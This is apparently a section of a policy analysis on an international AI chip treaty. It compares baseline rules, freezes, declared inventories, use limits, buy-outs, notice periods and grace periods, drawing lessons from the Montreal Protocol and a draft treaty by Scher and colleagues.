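
### Two states and four rules

Suppose state A has 2 million AI chips and state B has 1 million equally powerful ones when talks begin. The talks last a year, and each state can buy 500,000 more chips in that time.

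| Rule | A may keep | B may keep | Effect of buying 500,000 chips during the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical baseline: holdings when talks began | 2 million | 1 million | Neither state gets a larger allowance |
| Baseline at signature | 2 million, or 2.5 million if it buys | 1 million, or 1.5 million if it buys | The buyer's allowance rises by 500,000 |
| Equal cap | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | A has to give up 1 million chips instead of 500,000, and B reaches its cap sooner |
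| Equal cap, delayed five years for B | 1.5 million | Any number for five years, then 1.5 million | As above for A, while B starts its delay with 500,000 more |

If the baseline is set at signature, each state gains by buying chips during the talks, whatever the other does. If only B buys, it ends up with 75% as many chips as A. If only A buys, B ends up with 40%. Both will therefore probably buy, which leaves B with 60%. At $20,000 a chip, they spend $20 billion in total and sign a weaker treaty.

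An equal cap gives A no reason to buy chips it will have to give up, unless it expects payment for them or hopes to negotiate a higher cap. Under the delayed cap, B builds up its stock after signing instead of before. If B adds 500,000 chips a year, it catches up with A in the first year and has 3.5 million after five. It then has to give up 2 million, and the ozone record suggests that it would ask for payment.

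Even the historical baseline leaves some reasons to build. If the talks have a 40% chance of failing, there is a 40% chance that no treaty will be in force and the extra chips will be worth having. Extra chips also improve their owner's position during the talks, as in the bargaining models.

All four rules would have to limit computing power rather than the number of chips, because newer chips are more powerful. At the rate of improvement Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, replacing every chip with the latest model after five years would multiply total computing power by about eleven without adding any chips. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting in H100 equivalents.

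The example also helps explain objections to the company proposals. A cap on capability stops the leading company first and lets the others catch up, while making every company wait equally long preserves the leader's advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's first essay, in September, partly because Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

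### An early baseline and an immediate freeze

Scher and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for national legislation, not for its baselines or cut-off dates. The case for setting a baseline earlier than the first announcement is therefore inferred from the ozone record. Such a baseline would prevent states from raising their allowance by buying chips, just as the 1986 baseline prevented CFC producers in industrialised countries from raising theirs by increasing production.

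Using an earlier year as the baseline disadvantages countries that started late. A government that had just begun to build data centres would be held to its capacity in a year when it had almost none, and it would have good reason to object.

Verifying an early baseline means establishing who had which chips on a past date. Scher and colleagues would use several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the US government's export records show total shipments, not what is at a site now, and that its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs.

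Smuggling makes a baseline harder to agree on. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. China could get an allowance for these chips only if it admitted having them and the United States agreed to reward the smuggling.

An immediate freeze followed by slower cuts prevents growth between signature and the first cut. Developing countries had no such freeze and nearly doubled their CFC production. Slower cuts would let owners use their chips until they were outdated. Chipmakers would lose sales and developers would be left with half-finished data centres, so both would probably ask for exceptions.

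The ozone treaty made an exception for plants that were already under construction or contract. A similar exception for chips under contract would be risky, because companies can order far more than they receive, as Chinese internet companies did in 2023. Exempting only chips that the buyer had already received would be safer.

Inspectors could check a freeze at the largest sites fairly quickly. Scher and colleagues believe intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. Their draft also requires any factory that inspectors can't monitor to stop making AI chips until they can.

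### Declared inventories

A declared inventory makes it harder to hide chips and gives later limits a starting point. It also reveals where a country's computing power is. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, and their proposal would allow less intrusive checks there.

Whether owners gain by overstating or understating their chips depends on how the list of chips is used. If it sets an allowance or a payment, they gain by declaring too many, as Chinese ministries could gain by overstating CFC use in the 1990s. They gain by declaring too few if the list is used only to determine what inspectors will monitor. An agreement that used one list for both purposes would give some owners a reason to overstate their chips and others a reason to understate them.

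Inspectors would also have to check that the chips are real. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. Another method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal from trusted servers. This reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, so it would work poorly on stockpiles.

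### Limits on use instead of ownership

Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs but let owners keep running existing models on their chips. The ban would stop owners from training the most dangerous models on stockpiled chips, and owners would have less reason to resist because their chips would remain useful.

The main drawback of limiting how chips are used, rather than dismantling them, is that a country could break the agreement quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled existing chips and the supply chain, but they judge that monitoring is good enough to make dismantling unnecessary. The country with the largest stockpile could still break out fastest, which would give it bargaining leverage. Rivals with fewer chips would therefore object, as would companies that don't want inspectors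 near confidential work.

Limits on use also need the most demanding verification. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only slow external ones. The slow connections would be enough to send answers to users, but not to train a large model across many groups. They warn that developers may learn to spread training across many sites of around 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

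Chips that measure their own use would make inspections less intrusive, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. An agreement that started before about 2032 would therefore depend mainly on people visiting data centres.

### Buy-outs and cut-off dates

The draft treaty lets governments buy chips from their owners, or offer subsidised electricity to owners who move their chips to monitored sites. Scher and colleagues propose this to encourage owners to disclose smaller clusters, not to compensate countries for joining. They set no date after which new chips stop qualifying.

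A buy-out could also make an equal cap easier for state A to accept. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying its 500,000 surplus chips would cost roughly $16 billion. Taxpayers would object to the price, especially if the money went to a rival. And if A expected to get the full price for older chips, it could profit by buying more during the talks. Paying only the chips' current resale value would remove most of that profit, since an AI chip can lose more than half its value in two years.

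A cut-off date would remove the remaining incentive to stockpile chips before limits take effect. The Multilateral Fund's history suggests that negotiators should set the date no later than the start of talks and then keep it, unlike the fund, which moved its cut-off date for HCFC factories. It should be easier to establish when a chip was made or sold than when a chemical plant's capacity was installed, because chips have serial numbers and sales records.

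But a strict cut-off date conflicts with the original purpose of the payments, because the owner of a small cluster bought after the date would get nothing for declaring it and might hide it instead. One compromise would be to pay a much lower rate for late purchases, enough to cover the cost of moving the chips but not enough to make buying them worthwhile.

Inspectors would have to confirm that the purchased chips were gone or being monitored. Under the draft, even a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission.

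Buying chips does little if factories replace them. Scher and colleagues expect chips to last only a few years but factories to keep producing for many years, and they worry that a country might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. Their draft therefore requires American and Chinese consent for transfers of chipmaking equipment, and lets the two governments limit annual chip production to what is needed for replacements and modest growth.

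Al Ramiah and colleagues also list production quotas among their tools. The ozone record suggests that chipmakers would have a reason to produce more before the quotas took effect if the quotas were based on past output.

### How much notice to give

Short notice leaves less time to buy chips or finish a training run. The US used it successfully against last-minute purchases in 2022 and 2025, but a treaty can't appear overnight, because governments have to negotiate and ratify it in public. They can still keep individual deadlines short. An appendix to the draft treaty sets them by cluster size, and each is close to the time a cluster would need for a banned training run:

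| Computing power of the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registering the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Year 2 |

This principle is useful for setting a notice period because an owner who waits until the deadline has little or no time left for a banned run. It depends on owners not combining several small clusters. Scher and colleagues warn that staged deadlines might give states more opportunities to hide chips. The treaty text is stricter than the appendix, allowing only 120 days even for the smallest clusters it covers.

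The draft also lets the head of the treaty's technical body tighten a threshold without notice for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. After that, the US and China have to approve the change. This would keep companies from rushing to act before the limit tightens, but they couldn't point out mistakes beforehand, and a developer could lose an expensive training run halfway through. Governments might also object to giving one official this power.

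A short notice period works only if inspectors are ready. Scher and colleagues want governments to track clusters of more than 1,000 H100s, train staff and prepare buildings for relocated chips before the treaty takes effect. The months of negotiation would then give inspectors time to prepare, as well as giving buyers time to stockpile.

Belfield proposes a more gradual import agreement. It would begin with a registry of advanced chips, then add audits and eventually security features in the chips themselves. He thinks building such institutions may take years or decades, which would give governments time to learn what works. But a country that doubted it would ever qualify could spend those years importing chips, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024.

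The draft treaty requires a country to announce its withdrawal 12 months ahead and to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment before it leaves. That removes much of the benefit of joining to build capacity and then leaving. The requirement would also deter some governments from joining, and the other members would have to enforce it against a country that had already decided to leave.

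### The case for giving some countries longer

State B has little reason to accept a historical baseline that permanently holds it to half of A's computing power. If B refuses and keeps buying 500,000 chips a year, it will have 3.5 million after five years, the same number as under the delayed cap, but with no inspections and no cap to follow. If B would otherwise stay out of the agreement, a five-year delay leaves A no worse off in chip numbers and secures a limit when the delay ends.

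The ozone record supports this argument only in part, because China and India wanted money as well as the ten-year delay before they would join. For AI, this suggests that extra time may be necessary for agreement but may not be sufficient.

Belfield and Scher et al. propose offering access to chips instead of extra time. This may work for countries that can't make their own chips, but it may work less well for China, which kept out most H200s in 2026. China would probably not accept a permanent disadvantage in exchange for a promise of foreign chips that Washington could later withdraw.

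The strongest objection to a delay is that computing power has military and commercial uses, so A would be letting B overtake it. Industrialised countries faced a smaller risk with CFCs because they were giving them up themselves. A could reasonably refuse a treaty that left it with 1.5 million chips and B with 3.5 million.

A narrower grace period might satisfy both. B could declare its chips and admit inspectors from the first day, like everyone else, but have longer to meet the final cap. In the meantime it would have its own ceiling, say 2 million chips. After five years it would have at most 500,000 chips to give up instead of 2 million. Since the treaty would fix both the ceiling and the final cap in advance, building more chips would not increase B's allowance. A would still have to accept being behind for a few years, and would probably agree only if inspectors could show that B was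 keeping to its ceiling.
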